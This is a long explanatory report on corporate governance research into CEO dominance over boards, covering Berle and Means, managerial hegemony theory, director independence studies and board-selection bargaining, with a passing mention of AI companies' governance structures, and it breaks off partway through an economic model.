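# CEO dominance over boards: what corporate governance research finds and what it predicts for AI companies

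## How did control of large companies pass from owners to managers?

CEO dominance means that a company's chief executive holds more power in practice than the board of directors, which appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. Lawyers, economists and sociologists have argued for most of a century about how common it is. They start with the shareholders, because a board matters most as a check when no owner is close enough to the business to supervise it. This situation, in which the people who own a company's shares do not decide how it operates, is usually called the separation of ownership and control. It is also relevant to companies that build artificial intelligence. OpenAI has added a foundation, and Anthropic a trust, each of its own design, to the usual structure of shareholders, board and chief executive.

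### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

A share normally carries one vote. Shareholders use their votes to elect directors, usually once a year, and to approve a few large decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. They cannot give the chief executive orders. The board has that authority, and it appoints the chief executive, delegates the daily running of the company to them, and can dismiss them.

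Few shareholders attend the meeting where directors are elected, so nearly all votes are cast by proxy, meaning that shareholders sign a form authorizing someone else to vote for them. The company pays to send out these forms along with the names of the sitting board's nominees, and there are usually exactly as many nominees as seats. A shareholder who wants different directors has to nominate rivals and campaign for them (a proxy fight), and normally has to fund the campaign up front.

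Courts seldom intervene in board decisions. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and they do not judge a decision by how it turned out. A shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly careless. A board therefore runs little legal risk if it keeps a poor chief executive or dismisses a good one.

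The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most listed companies to fill a majority of board seats with independent directors, who are not employees and have no material business ties to the company. They exempt controlled companies, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Founders often reach that level with supervoting shares, which carry more votes than their economic value would give.

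A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its board still hires and fires the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations.

### What Berle and Means counted

The classic account of owners losing control is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. Most of its ownership figures had appeared a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), in which Means tried to establish who controlled the 200 largest American companies outside finance.

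Gardiner Means distinguished between an interest in a business, meaning an expectation of benefiting from it, and powers over it. An owner normally has both, but different people can hold them. For example, a child may own a business while a guardian holds almost all the power over it. Economists had used only two terms, ownership and management. Means added a third, control, which he said belonged, for practical purposes, to whoever had the actual power to select the board of directors or a majority of it.

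The 200 companies were 42 railroads, 52 utilities and 106 industrial firms. At the end of 1929 they held about 48 percent of the assets of all nonfinancial American corporations. Means sorted them into five kinds of control, except those in receivership.

| Kind of control | How a company qualified | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | A compact group owned 80 percent or more | 6% | 4% |
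| Majority ownership | A group owned more than half, with over 20 percent in public hands | 5% | 2% |
| Legal device | A small investment carried voting control | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | The largest interest was roughly 20 percent or more, but short of half | 23% | 14% |
| Management control | No holder had enough shares to dominate | 44% | 58% |
| In receivership | | 1% | negligible |

The thresholds were rough. Means judged that a few holders had control with stakes below 20 percent. When the largest stake was between 5 and 20 percent, he usually treated control as joint and counted half the company in each class. He knew of no dominant stake above 5 percent in any company that he placed wholly under management control.

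Some of the legal devices that let people control a company with a small investment are familiar today. In 1929 the Cities Service Company sold a million preferred shares with a par value of $1 to a single firm, H. L. Doherty & Co. Each preferred share carried one vote, while each common share carried a twentieth of a vote. For $1 million, the firm got 27 percent of the votes in a company with assets of about $1 billion, and the other shareholders were too scattered to outvote it. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid, a stack of holding companies in which each owns a controlling stake in the next one down. By investing less than $20 million, they controlled eight major railroads with combined assets of over $2 billion.

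Whether a company was under minority or management control depended on who would win a fight for shareholders' votes. Means gave the example of John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 percent of the Standard Oil Company of Indiana and asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense, hired eminent lawyers, and won with 59 percent of the outstanding votes. Means wondered whether a less wealthy and less famous man could have won with the same stake.

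The standard example of management control is AT&T, the telephone company, then the largest utility in the country. According to Lipartito and Morii's *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*, it had about 7,000 shareholders in 1900, 140,000 by 1920 and about 450,000 by 1929. Means found that no shareholder owned as much as 1 percent of the stock and that the twenty largest together owned 4.6 percent.

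At an election, a small shareholder could stay away, attend and cast a vote too small to matter, or sign the proxy form, which passed her vote to a committee that management had picked. Management could therefore, in effect, name its own successors year after year while owning almost none of the company's stock. The only close parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals, who select the next pope.

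He acknowledged that shareholders could revolt, but only under unusual provocation. Shareholders of the Childs restaurant chain, for example, removed a management that, according to its opponents, had made itself unpopular by trying to turn customers into vegetarians.

The directors' own voting power, as well as scattered shareholding, helped AT&T's managers. Between 1905 and 1907 the financier Clarence Mackay bought about 5 percent of the company, four times the next largest holding, and asked for a seat on the board. The president, Frederick Fish, consulted the other directors and refused, saying that no particular block of stock should have its own representative. As Lipartito and Morii point out, this was a little disingenuous, since several outside interests already had seats. The directors could safely refuse Mackay because they were voting 36 percent of the stock themselves, not counting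 proxies, through a trust agreement over shares in the company's own treasury.

### Was ownership really so dispersed?

Means acknowledged that he had reasonably reliable information on only nearly two-thirds of the companies. For some of the others, he relied on newspaper reports and what people on Wall Street generally believed. The industrial firms were the least certain. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) re-examined the book's count and found a larger problem. Berle and Means put about 88 companies under management control, but only 21 of them, about a tenth of the full sample, were there because direct evidence showed no holder with 20 percent. For the rest, either Berle and Means presumed that management was in charge, or the company's dominant shareholder was another company under management control.

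AT&T was also unusual. Only ten American corporations had more than 100,000 shareholders around 1930. Among the 150 large companies for which Lipartito and Morii had figures, the median was 19,000.

In 1940 the Temporary National Economic Committee, an inquiry set up by Congress and President Roosevelt, produced a better count. It used legal powers to obtain data on the twenty largest shareholdings in each of the 200 largest non-financial companies. It found that only 61 of the companies had no center of control. Families controlled 77, other corporations controlled 56, and the two jointly controlled six.

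The economist Robert Gordon then reanalyzed the same data and reached nearly the same conclusion as Berle and Means. He dropped 24 companies, nearly all of them majority-owned subsidiaries, which left 176. The committee had found a dominant group in 118 of those, but in 60 the group's stake was under 30 percent, and in 33 of the 60 two or more families or corporations shared it. Gordon thought that small, compact groups controlled probably fewer than a third of the 176 through their own shareholdings. The disagreement was over how large a block has to be, and how united its owners, before it counts as control, not over the shareholdings themselves.

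Later studies disagreed on the same point. Robert Larner set the threshold for a controlling stake at 10 percent and found that 85 percent of the 200 largest non-financial companies had no controlling owner in 1963. Jean-Marie Chevalier used 5 percent and found that managers controlled only 40 percent of the 200 largest manufacturers in 1965. In 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin collected conflicting results like these and argued that the separation of ownership and control might be a "pseudofact", something a discipline believes because everyone in it repeats it. Cheffins and Bank answer that 5 percent is about the strictest realistic test, since a smaller stake would rarely decide a vote. They suspect, though they admit this is speculation, that the sceptical studies would mostly have found managers in charge if they had used 10 percent.

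Leslie Hannah, a business historian, argued in 2007 that family and personal capitalism still prevailed in the United States in 1900, and that the country was well behind London in separating ownership from control. As part of his evidence, he noted that only 123 companies had shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Cheffins and Bank reply that the exchange was selective about what it listed, and that 682 companies had shares trading on American markets that year. They also cite a sample of 40 of the largest companies, only five of which had a majority owner, but they concede that separation was not yet the norm. Hannah accepts that personal capitalism retreated fast in the 1920s, so his disagreement is mostly about when the separation happened and whether America led.

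Clifford Holderness's objection rests on more recent data. He drew a random sample of 375 listed American companies for 1995 and found that 96 percent had at least one shareholder with 5 percent or more. In those companies the largest block averaged 26 percent. But most listed companies are small, and small companies have more concentrated ownership, so his result doesn't show that Berle and Means were wrong about the largest ones. Cheffins and Bank compare it with a study of the 500 largest companies from about the same time, which found that 61 percent had no shareholder with 10 percent or more and 86 percent had none with 20 percent or more. They also think Holderness's figures are high even for smaller companies, because broader surveys found far fewer blocks. They conclude that ownership and control never fully separated in America, but that the separation is still a fair starting point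 for understanding very large companies. That seems right, as long as it isn't applied to listed companies in general.

### Why the owners let go

Berle and Means may have been early, but the trend they described continued. In *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, Cheffins dates the consolidation of the separation of ownership from control to the years after the Second World War. A study he cites found that by 1950 at least three-quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large companies owned less than 1 percent of the voting stock.

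For decades most writers thought the cause was too obvious to need much discussion. They reasoned that a very large company needs more capital than any family can supply, so it sells shares to thousands of strangers. It also needs people who can manage a large organisation, and it will find better ones if they do not have to own a large share of the company. The historian Alfred Chandler made this argument most fully. He held that mass production and national markets favoured firms that built hierarchies of career managers, and that those firms came to dominate their industries.

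The trouble is that German and Japanese companies grew large too, and their shares stayed in far fewer hands. By the 1990s they seemed to be beating American rivals. Size alone cannot be the explanation, and Cheffins doubts that there is a single one. Several events gave American owners a reason to sell or diluted those who stayed:

- A merger wave between 1897 and 1903 rolled local family firms into national companies, and many of the former proprietors took cash or shares and retired.
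- Sharp tax rises during the First World War pushed the rich out of shares and into tax-favored investments, while middle-class savers bought in. The *New York Times* reported something similar in 1943, as wealthy families and estates sold large holdings piecemeal to small investors.
- The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 had dismantled the pyramids in the utility industry by the early 1950s.
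- Companies that grew by acquisition after 1945 often paid with newly issued shares, which shrank the founding family's percentage each time.

The federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which forced companies to disclose more to investors, are a weaker explanation for the spread of share ownership. The number of shareholders stayed flat for years after the laws passed, when it should have risen soon afterwards if they had made small investors confident enough to buy the founders out.

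### From small investors to institutions

Institutional investors have since replaced the scattered individual shareholders whom Berle and Means described. Mutual funds, pension funds and insurance companies owned 18 percent of American corporate equity in 1970 and 47 percent in 2008, according to figures that Cheffins and Bank collected. In 2019, Cheffins wrote that institutional investors held most public company shares.

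Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon wrote in 2013 that the premise of dispersed ownership was no longer correct, and Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Scott Hirst argued in 2017 that ownership had become significantly more concentrated than in 1932. Cheffins objects that the 2017 comparison left out all companies with a dominant shareholder, which made up most of the Berle and Means sample but are rare among large companies today. He cites a 2016 study that classed only 105 companies in the S&P 1500 index, or 7 percent, as controlled, even though it used a looser test than the stock exchanges do. The study counted any company with a 30 percent shareholder, as well as any in which special classes of shares gave someone effective control. Special shares were the reason in 78 of the 105.

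Ownership has since changed in two ways. In most large companies, no single investor can elect the board, just as none could at AT&T, but a few dozen fund managers could now do it together, which AT&T's 450,000 small savers never could. Cheffins expects that they mostly won't, partly because of the growth of index funds. Funds marketed as simple and low-cost have little reason to spend money supervising managers. In a small group of companies, many of them technology firms, the founders have kept control by giving their own shares extra votes. The person who holds those votes may also be the chief executive, but Means would not have called that management control.

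### The board or the chief executive?

All of this evidence concerns shareholdings. With the qualifications above, it shows that shareholders in most very large companies do not really choose the directors, but it does not show who does.

Means wrote that "management" could mean the board of directors for some purposes and include the senior executives for others. His account of the proxy system says that "the existing management" picks the committee that casts the votes, which leaves unclear whether the directors or the chief executive does the picking. His table would therefore put two different kinds of company without a dominant owner in the same row. In one, the directors pick the committee, so the board perpetuates itself but might still be able to dismiss a chief executive who performs badly. In the other, the chief executive picks the committee, so the directors owe their seats to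 the person they supervise.

According to Lipartito and Morii, Zeitlin objected that Berle and Means had assumed, but never demonstrated, that managers gain control of a company once no united group of owners holds some minimum percentage of its shares. Better records of share ownership would not resolve this objection. Lipartito and Morii think later readers confused the issue by treating Berle and Means's book as a study of hired managers and their motives, when its subject was control, which a family, a bank, a board or an executive might hold.

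The old cases weakly suggest that power lay with the executive rather than the board. At Standard Oil of Indiana, the whole board sided with Stewart against the company's largest shareholder, though Stewart chaired that board and Means called him the driving force behind much of the company's activity. AT&T's president wrote to refuse Mackay his seat, but he consulted his directors first, and the episode doesn't show whether they could have overruled him. Better evidence would show who proposes new directors and what directors do when they disagree with the chief executive. Managerial hegemony theory addresses these questions by claiming that boards have the legal authority while the chief executive has the real power.

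## What does managerial hegemony theory claim, and by what means would a chief executive dominate a board?

Managerial hegemony theory claims that the chief executive holds the real power and that the board mostly ratifies what management has already decided. Berle and Means did not go that far, and Mizruchi (2004) thinks that later theorists read Berle and Means's views on the board selectively and misleadingly. Researchers asked directors and executives what boards really did.

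### What directors told the researchers

Myles Mace, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed executives and directors for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971). According to *Corporate Governance Since the Managerial Capitalism Era* (Cheffins, 2015), Mace found that boards rarely asked discerning questions or meaningfully measured executives' performance, and would consider dismissing the chief executive only in a crisis. In most companies, the president had picked the directors. Directors still gave useful advice, and executives prepared more carefully because they had to face the board.

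Other accounts from the period match his. Cheffins quotes the chairman of a manufacturing company who complained to the *Wall Street Journal* in 1960 that too many boards spent most of their time "talking about shooting, fishing, and women." A 1968 study of directors reported absenteeism, infrequent meetings and regular sessions of an hour or less.

In *Corporate Control, Corporate Power* (1981), the economist Edward Herman examined how large companies chose their directors, how much outside directors mattered, and how shared directorships linked companies to one another. He concluded that managers had more power than bankers or families, and explained this by what he called strategic position. People in the top offices control a company's information and its process for electing directors, so they hardly need to own shares to hold power. Herman thought that companies still pursued growth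 and profits after the rise of managers, and were no more socially responsible than before.

For *Pawns or Potentates* (1989), Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver surveyed a large sample of directors of listed American companies, using questionnaires and interviews. They concluded that directors had great power in law but behaved more like the chief executive's pawns. Lorsch (2013) recalls the reasoning in *America's Changing Corporate Boardrooms*. A board could draw power from its legal authority, from agreement among its members, or from a chief executive who was willing to listen. Its legal authority was less useful than it looked, because a board can't threaten dismissal or a pay cut every time it disagrees with the chief executive. Agreement among directors was a stronger source of power, since even a stubborn chief executive would seldom hold out for long against a united board.

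Directors rarely united, though. Most believed it was improper to criticize the chief executive in a meeting or to talk among themselves without the chief executive there. Jay Conger and Edward Lawler, in strategy+business's *From Meek to Mighty*, add that outside directors barely knew one another, and that each was closer to the chief executive than to the rest of the board. Even when the outsiders had a majority, as they often did, they had no means of using it.

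The Business Roundtable, which lobbies for chief executives, replied that the research must be flawed, because its members did recognize their boards' right to rule. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, agreed with the book. Both reactions are weak evidence, since each side said what suited it. The directors' answers deserve more weight, because people seldom exaggerate their own helplessness to a researcher. Interviews, including Mace's, can establish that directors kept quiet, but it's much harder to learn from them whether a more outspoken board would have decided differently.

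### What would an observer in the boardroom see?

A quiet board may be dominated by its chief executive, or it may agree with a competent one. Agency theory, stewardship theory and resource dependence theory also try to explain what boards do. *Understanding governance and corporate boards* found that these three were the most common theories in its sample of research on boards. Agency theory was much more common than the other two in the field as a whole.

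Agency theorists treat managers as agents whose interests differ from the owners', and the board as one device for limiting the harm to owners. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen divided decision-making between managers, who propose decisions and carry them out, and the board, which ratifies them and monitors the results. A board that approves nearly everything therefore roughly fits their account, provided that it would sometimes refuse. They also wanted senior managers on the board. *The Multiple Roles of Corporate Boards of Directors* (Dallas, 2003) explains that these managers compete for the top job, while the outside directors rank them and settle their disputes. On Fama and Jensen's account, outside directors do this conscientiously because they want a reputation as experts in controlling decisions.

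Dallas describes two variants of agency theory. Some theorists think inside directors are the better monitors because they watch the chief executive at work, while outsiders see mainly financial results and can't easily tell a bad decision from bad luck. Other theorists argue that heavy debt, high dividends or a large shareholding by managers can discipline a company more cheaply than a board can. On this view, a passive board is not a concern in a company with one of those substitutes, though Dallas finds at most moderate support for the idea.

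Stewardship theorists, among them Lex Donaldson and James Davis, doubt that the conflict of interest exists. They think most executives want to do the job well, and that a company benefits from giving one person clear authority. They would expect the chief executive to chair the board and the directors to give advice.

Resource dependence theorists think companies use board seats to get things they need from outside, such as credit, information or respectability. They would count the bankers, lawyers and consultants on a board. Dallas reports that these directors, together with people employed by related businesses, made up 26 percent of board members between 1970 and 1980. A banker on the board can help the company borrow and can also press it to borrow prudently. But the banker also wants the company's business, and the chief executive has a lot of say over who gets it, so a supporter of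 managerial hegemony theory would consider the banker unlikely to challenge the chief executive.

| Theory | Who sits on the board | What happens in a normal meeting | What happens when results are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial hegemony | People the chief executive chose or approved | Directors approve proposals and ask few hard questions | Directors wait for a crisis |
| Agency (Fama and Jensen) | Senior managers, plus outsiders with reputations to protect | Outsiders ratify most proposals, refuse some, and compare the managers | Outsiders replace the chief executive, perhaps with an internal rival |
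| Stewardship | People who know the business, often with the chief executive in the chair | Directors discuss strategy and give advice | Directors help the chief executive to recover |
| Resource dependence | Bankers, lawyers, customers, suppliers | Directors supply contacts and outside news | The company recruits directors with connections it lacks |

Normal meetings would look much the same under all four theories, so an observer learns most when the directors disagree with the chief executive or the company does badly. Even good conduct by executives is ambiguous evidence. Cheffins finds that gross misbehavior was fairly rare in the 1950s and 1960s, although neither boards nor shareholders supervised executives much. A stewardship theorist could cite this as support. Cheffins gives some credit to executives' moral restraint, but he also points to strong unions, cautious banks, close regulation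 and a lack of competition, which limited what ambitious executives could attempt. More than one theory can also be true of the same company, since a chief executive can dominate the board and still run the company honestly, and a director can bring in useful contacts while failing to supervise anyone.

### Seats, the agenda and the chair

In *Power in Top Management Teams* (1992), Sydney Finkelstein divided executives' power by its source. Structural power comes from formal position, ownership power from shares or from being a founder or a founder's relative, expert power from knowledge and experience, and prestige power from standing and connections outside the company. He devised the scheme to compare executives, but it can also be used to classify the ways a chief executive might dominate a board.

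A chief executive uses structural power most directly by choosing the directors. Lorsch and MacIver found that the chief executive often had the most say in filling a vacant seat, and that new directors often felt beholden as a result. *The Twenty-First Century Boardroom*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that a chief executive who can name directors and force out those who object controls the board instead of being accountable to it.

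Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack tested the effect in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (1999). They compared companies where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or where no such committee existed, with companies that kept the chief executive out of the process. When the chief executive was involved, companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, such as business ties to the company. The stock market also reacted less favorably when these companies appointed independent directors. Investors apparently valued formally independent directors less if the chief executive had helped choose them.

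A weakness of the study is that companies don't assign chief executives to nominating committees at random. A board that lets its chief executive pick directors is probably deferential in other ways too, so the committee seat may be a symptom of dominance as much as a cause. Economists have since modeled board selection as a bargain between the chief executive and the board. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) surveys the literature and concludes that boards seem to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. Other researchers count co-opted directors, those who joined after the chief executive took office, and ask whether these directors are slower to dismiss that executive.

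A chief executive can also choose directors who resemble them, even if those directors have no business ties that a rule could forbid. In *Who Shall Govern?* (1995), James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that new directors tended to be demographically similar to the chief executive when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and to the existing directors when the board was more powerful.

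The chair decides what directors discuss at board meetings. In almost all the companies that Lorsch and MacIver studied, the chief executive was also the chair, and so set the agenda, decided how long to spend on each item and could encourage a director to speak or not. The typical board met six times a year for about a day. A chief executive who filled half of that day with slides would leave little time for awkward subjects without having to forbid them. The MIT Sloan Management Review article criticizes "show and tell" presentations and boards that spend time on transactions they could have left to management.

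The MIT Sloan Management Review article cites a survey by the executive search firm Korn/Ferry in which about 63 percent of chief executives thought that giving the chair to someone else would diminish their authority. The article opposes splitting the roles of chair and chief executive, arguing that two leaders would create confusion about who decides. It prefers a lead director who helps set the agenda and convenes the independent directors. According to Lorsch, the share of S&P 500 companies that split the roles rose from 20 percent in 1999 to 37 percent in 2009.

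A chief executive can also use the position to hand out favors. Conger and Lawler note that many directors in the 1980s sold consulting services to the company or worked for the chief executive. They also describe a harsher argument from Allan Kennedy's *The End of Shareholder Value* (2000). Kennedy said that almost two-thirds of the directors at most companies were current or former chief executives of other companies, and that they looked after one another by supporting generous option plans on each other's boards. Conger and Lawler share some of his worry about pay but say that people may question how much of this was deliberate collusion.

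### Knowing more than the directors

Expert power is harder to take away, because a chief executive has it even without wanting to dominate anyone. Experienced directors told Lorsch and MacIver that they had needed a year or more to understand the company's business. Even then, they knew much less than someone who worked on it full time, and they got most of their information from the chief executive and his or her subordinates. Lorsch argues that this arrangement shifts power toward managers even if they aren't hiding anything on purpose, since a director who wants to challenge a forecast usually has to rely on figures from the people who made it.

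Inside directors know the business, but their careers depend on the chief executive, whom they would have to criticize. In a 1993 speech quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review, J. G. Smale said that inside directors, for governance purposes, "are essentially useless." That's probably too strong, because an insider's presence at least lets outside directors judge a possible successor. But insiders' dependence on the chief executive does explain why few people now propose them as the main check.

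Two corporate scandals of the early 2000s illustrate the difference between a board that lacks information and one that defers to management. Lorsch read hundreds of pages of exhibits and testimony as a potential expert witness in lawsuits against the directors of Enron, an energy company, and Tyco, a conglomerate. He came away thinking that both boards were in thrall to their chief executives. At Tyco, management had hidden questionable payments to a supposedly independent director, and the rest of the board found out only when another director noticed a footnote in Tyco's annual filing. At Enron, the board knew about the problematic transactions and approved them. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, warned the audit committee that some of them were highly risky, but the committee trusted the executives.

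Better information might have helped Tyco's directors sooner, but Enron's directors already had the warning and needed the willingness to act on it. A reform that deals only with information, or only with directors' independence, would therefore miss part of the problem.

According to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, it's wishful thinking to expect part-time directors to see the right strategy before full-time managers do. The article proposes judging directors in hindsight, by whether they investigated and acted once profits had fallen for too long to be a temporary dip. Directors can meet that standard with fairly ordinary information, such as the share price and several years of annual results, but it means they will often act late.

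### Friends and flatterers

A chief executive with prestige knows many people who might become directors, and can help those who do. The exchanges' definition of an independent director covers employment, family and money, but has no specific rule about friendship. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim measured social ties between directors and chief executives at Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They checked whether a director and the chief executive shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline, an industry, or a connection through a third person. They treated the director as socially dependent if at least two of these six ties were present.

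By the conventional definition, 87 percent of the boards were independent. After Hwang and Kim added the social test, only 62 percent were. The boards that passed both tests paid the chief executive less, and their chief executives were more likely to leave after poor results. But Hwang and Kim inferred friendship from biographies. Two economists from Ohio may never have met, or may dislike each other, and counting such pairs as friends would make the 62 percent figure too low.

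In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012), Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate found that S&P 1500 companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors who already had ties to the chief executive. They also found that these ties reduced a company's value, especially where it had few other checks on management. Because a struggling company might appoint different kinds of directors from a thriving one, they looked at what happened when directors died or retired, which changes the number of ties on a board for reasons that usually have little to do with how the company is doing. Retirements are less convincing than deaths, since a director can time a retirement to avoid trouble, but this is still the best evidence that connections weaken supervision and don't merely accompany weak supervision.

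Friendship may also do some good. In *Collaboration in the Boardroom* (1999), Westphal surveyed chief executives and outside directors and found that directors with friendly ties to the chief executive gave more advice, apparently without monitoring less. This makes sense, since people ask for help more readily from someone they trust. His results may differ from Fracassi and Tate's because he measured monitoring by asking the participants how much took place, and a director who likes the chief executive may unintentionally overrate it.

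According to Emerald, a publisher of management research, Westphal also surveyed 760 outside directors at 300 companies chosen at random from an index of large and mid-sized American firms. The study compared directors' ingratiation, advice and monitoring over the previous twelve months. Directors who ingratiated themselves benefited, chiefly through recommendations for seats on other boards, while those who monitored more closely lost out. Women and members of ethnic minorities were rewarded less than white men for the same amount of advice or ingratiation, and punished more for the same amount of monitoring.

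This finding is a particular problem for Fama and Jensen's argument, which relies on outside directors wanting to be known as good monitors. If the people who recommend directors are mostly executives and other directors, a director known for vigilance might not get another seat, which most directors will want at some point. A public failure such as Enron's also hurts directors' reputations, but most directors will never be on the board of a company that fails that way.

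Professional managers like AT&T's had almost no ownership power. A founder with most of the votes can elect and remove directors, and so has little need to flatter them. Finkelstein also counted founder status as a source of ownership power, even without a large shareholding. Directors may still see a founder who has sold most of their shares as indispensable to the company.

### Silence

Directors can also leave a chief executive unchallenged when the chief executive has done nothing to silence them. Suppose that eight outside directors each privately believe the strategy is failing. Each hears no complaint from the other seven, concludes that they are satisfied, and decides that a lone objection would be rude and useless. The strategy continues because the board appears to support it, although none of the directors does. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

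For *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (2005), Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed several outside directors at each of a large number of medium-sized American companies, so they could compare each director's opinion with what colleagues assumed it to be. At companies that were doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how far the others shared their concerns about strategy. They were then less likely to speak up, and the company was more likely to keep its strategy. The evidence that their silence affected strategy is weaker than the evidence for the other findings, because a company can have other reasons to persist with a failing plan, such as sunk investments.

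The boardroom norms that Lorsch and MacIver described encourage this result. The MIT Sloan Management Review article explains that the accepted way to object was to ask a penetrating question. If other directors joined in and the tone grew critical, the chief executive would understand that they objected. But the first director to ask could not easily find out beforehand whether others would follow, because directors believed they shouldn't talk privately. Dallas adds that psychological research on groups generally finds strong pressure to conform, and more influence for people at the top of a hierarchy. She therefore doubts that outside directors stay independent for long when the chief executive chairs their meetings. On this evidence, private meetings of the outside directors should help more than most reforms, since they are easy to arrange and let directors discover that they agree.

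### Does the theory describe a past era?

Lorsch later told Robert Rock, in *The Professor Jay Lorsch*, that directors had probably been more like pawns at the time of the book and were now more like potentates. By his account, during the 1990s many boards became smaller, began meeting without the chief executive, found a leader other than the chief executive and gave independent directors control over nominations. He says directors adopted these practices willingly because the changes addressed problems they had complained about in his survey.

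Board membership did change. Jeffrey Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, finds that independent directors' share of board seats at large public companies rose from about 20 percent to about 75 percent, while the standards for independence grew stricter. Dallas reports that the average board had five insiders in 1973, three in 1993, and two out of eleven directors in 1998.

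Most large American companies had moved away from insider-majority boards before stock exchange rules required a majority of independent directors. Lorsch cites a finding that by 1997 only 2 percent of S&P 500 companies still had a majority of insiders on their boards. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq changed their listing rules in 2003, after the scandals at Enron, Tyco and WorldCom. The rules did force some boards to change, because some directors, such as a company's outside lawyer, are neither insiders nor independent.

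Besides the independent majority, the rules have three other main parts:

- At the New York exchange, independent directors alone must fill the committees that nominate directors and set executives' pay. Nasdaq let a majority of the independent directors make those decisions without a committee.
- Directors must hold regular sessions without management.
- The board must decide that each independent director has no material relationship with the company. The New York exchange also sets fixed limits. For example, a director doesn't qualify if he or she worked for the company in the past three years, or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, apart from director's fees.

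The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put audit committees in charge of hiring and overseeing the outside auditor. Before that, management usually chose the auditor and set its fee, and the board simply approved the choice. Within a few years, most of the directors and executives Lorsch talked to, including people who had complained about the burden, said the Act had improved financial reporting.

These changes weakened structural power most. Shivdasani and Yermack had found it harmful for chief executives to sit on the nominating committee, and companies subject to the full rules can no longer allow it. Private sessions also let directors find out that they share a doubt. But under the exchanges' rules, a chief executive can still chair the board, suggest candidates to the committee, or make clear which ones would be unwelcome. In *Impasse in Corporate Law Reform*, the law professor Stephen Diamond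 asks what difference the rules make if shareholders have no meaningful role in choosing the independent directors. A nominating committee would then pick its own successors, much as AT&T's managers once did. The MIT Sloan Management Review article also described this risk, and warned that cronyism among directors is no better than dominance by the chief executive.

The independent majority also had the worst record of any part of the reform. Lorsch (2014), in *How Boardroom History Is Writing Its Future*, points out that the boards of Enron, Tyco and WorldCom all had independent majorities, along with audit, pay and governance committees. Hermalin and Weisbach's survey found that board composition was unrelated to company performance but correlated with particular decisions, including those on replacing the chief executive and on pay.

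Chief executives can also use flattery and persuasion to influence independent directors. In *Board Games* (1998), Westphal found that they did this more when boards became formally more independent, and that it offset the effect of the change on strategy and on the chief executive's pay. This makes the number of independent directors a poor measure of how independently they behave, though it doesn't prove that the 2003 rules failed, because the changes he studied came before them.

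The rules did least to reduce directors' dependence on management for information, and may have made it worse. Lorsch says the demand for independence filled boards with people who lacked deep experience in the company's industry, and he doubts that such people can be truly independent. He partly blames this for the weakness of bank boards before the 2008 crisis, when too few directors understood finance. After the Treasury became a major shareholder in Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, people with more financial experience replaced several directors on each board.

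Lorsch's more optimistic evidence doesn't remove this worry. It comes from his consulting, his conversations with directors, his own service on boards, public cases of dismissal, and preliminary results from a survey in which directors said they understood their role and felt highly comfortable with the information they received. A similar survey in the 1980s had bleak results, so directors evidently don't always flatter themselves, and boards probably do work better now. But directors' comfort with their information is weak evidence that it is adequate, because they can't easily notice the absence of something management never mentioned. Enron's directors also expressed great confidence in their executives.

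Dallas proposed a more direct remedy in 2003. Independent directors would appoint a full-time ombudsperson for three years. The ombudsperson would have access to every meeting and all company information, and would report to the independent directors and the shareholders. The stock exchanges never required anything like it. Audit committees can hire their own advisers and question the auditor without management present, which gives directors an independent view of the accounts. On most other subjects, including strategy, products and the performance of the chief executive's team, directors still rely mainly on what management tells them.

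## Why would directors who can dismiss a chief executive give up their independence?

Since 2003 the stock exchanges have given independent directors formal power over who joins most boards, so directors could insist on strict colleagues. Economists explain why they might not by treating board seats as a matter for bargaining between directors and the chief executive. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board that the chief executive helps to choose could supervise him or her effectively, as many boards apparently do. They argue that a chief executive's influence over the board depends on how much better he or she seems than the likely successors. A chief executive can therefore get friendlier directors after excellent results but not after poor ones.

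### The bargain

The model has two periods and runs as follows:

1. The company reports its first results, and the board uses them to estimate the chief executive's ability.
2. The board either dismisses the chief executive or bargains with them over pay and new directors.
3. The board, with any new members, decides whether to look further into the chief executive's ability, which takes time and effort.
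4. The board keeps or replaces the chief executive in light of what it learned, and the company earns its second-period profits.

A chief executive who keeps the job after the first results does not want the board to investigate further, because new information could only put that job at risk. They also enjoy being in charge, and no contract could compensate them for losing that. They therefore bargain for more pay and for directors who would find it hard to investigate them, such as subordinates or friends.

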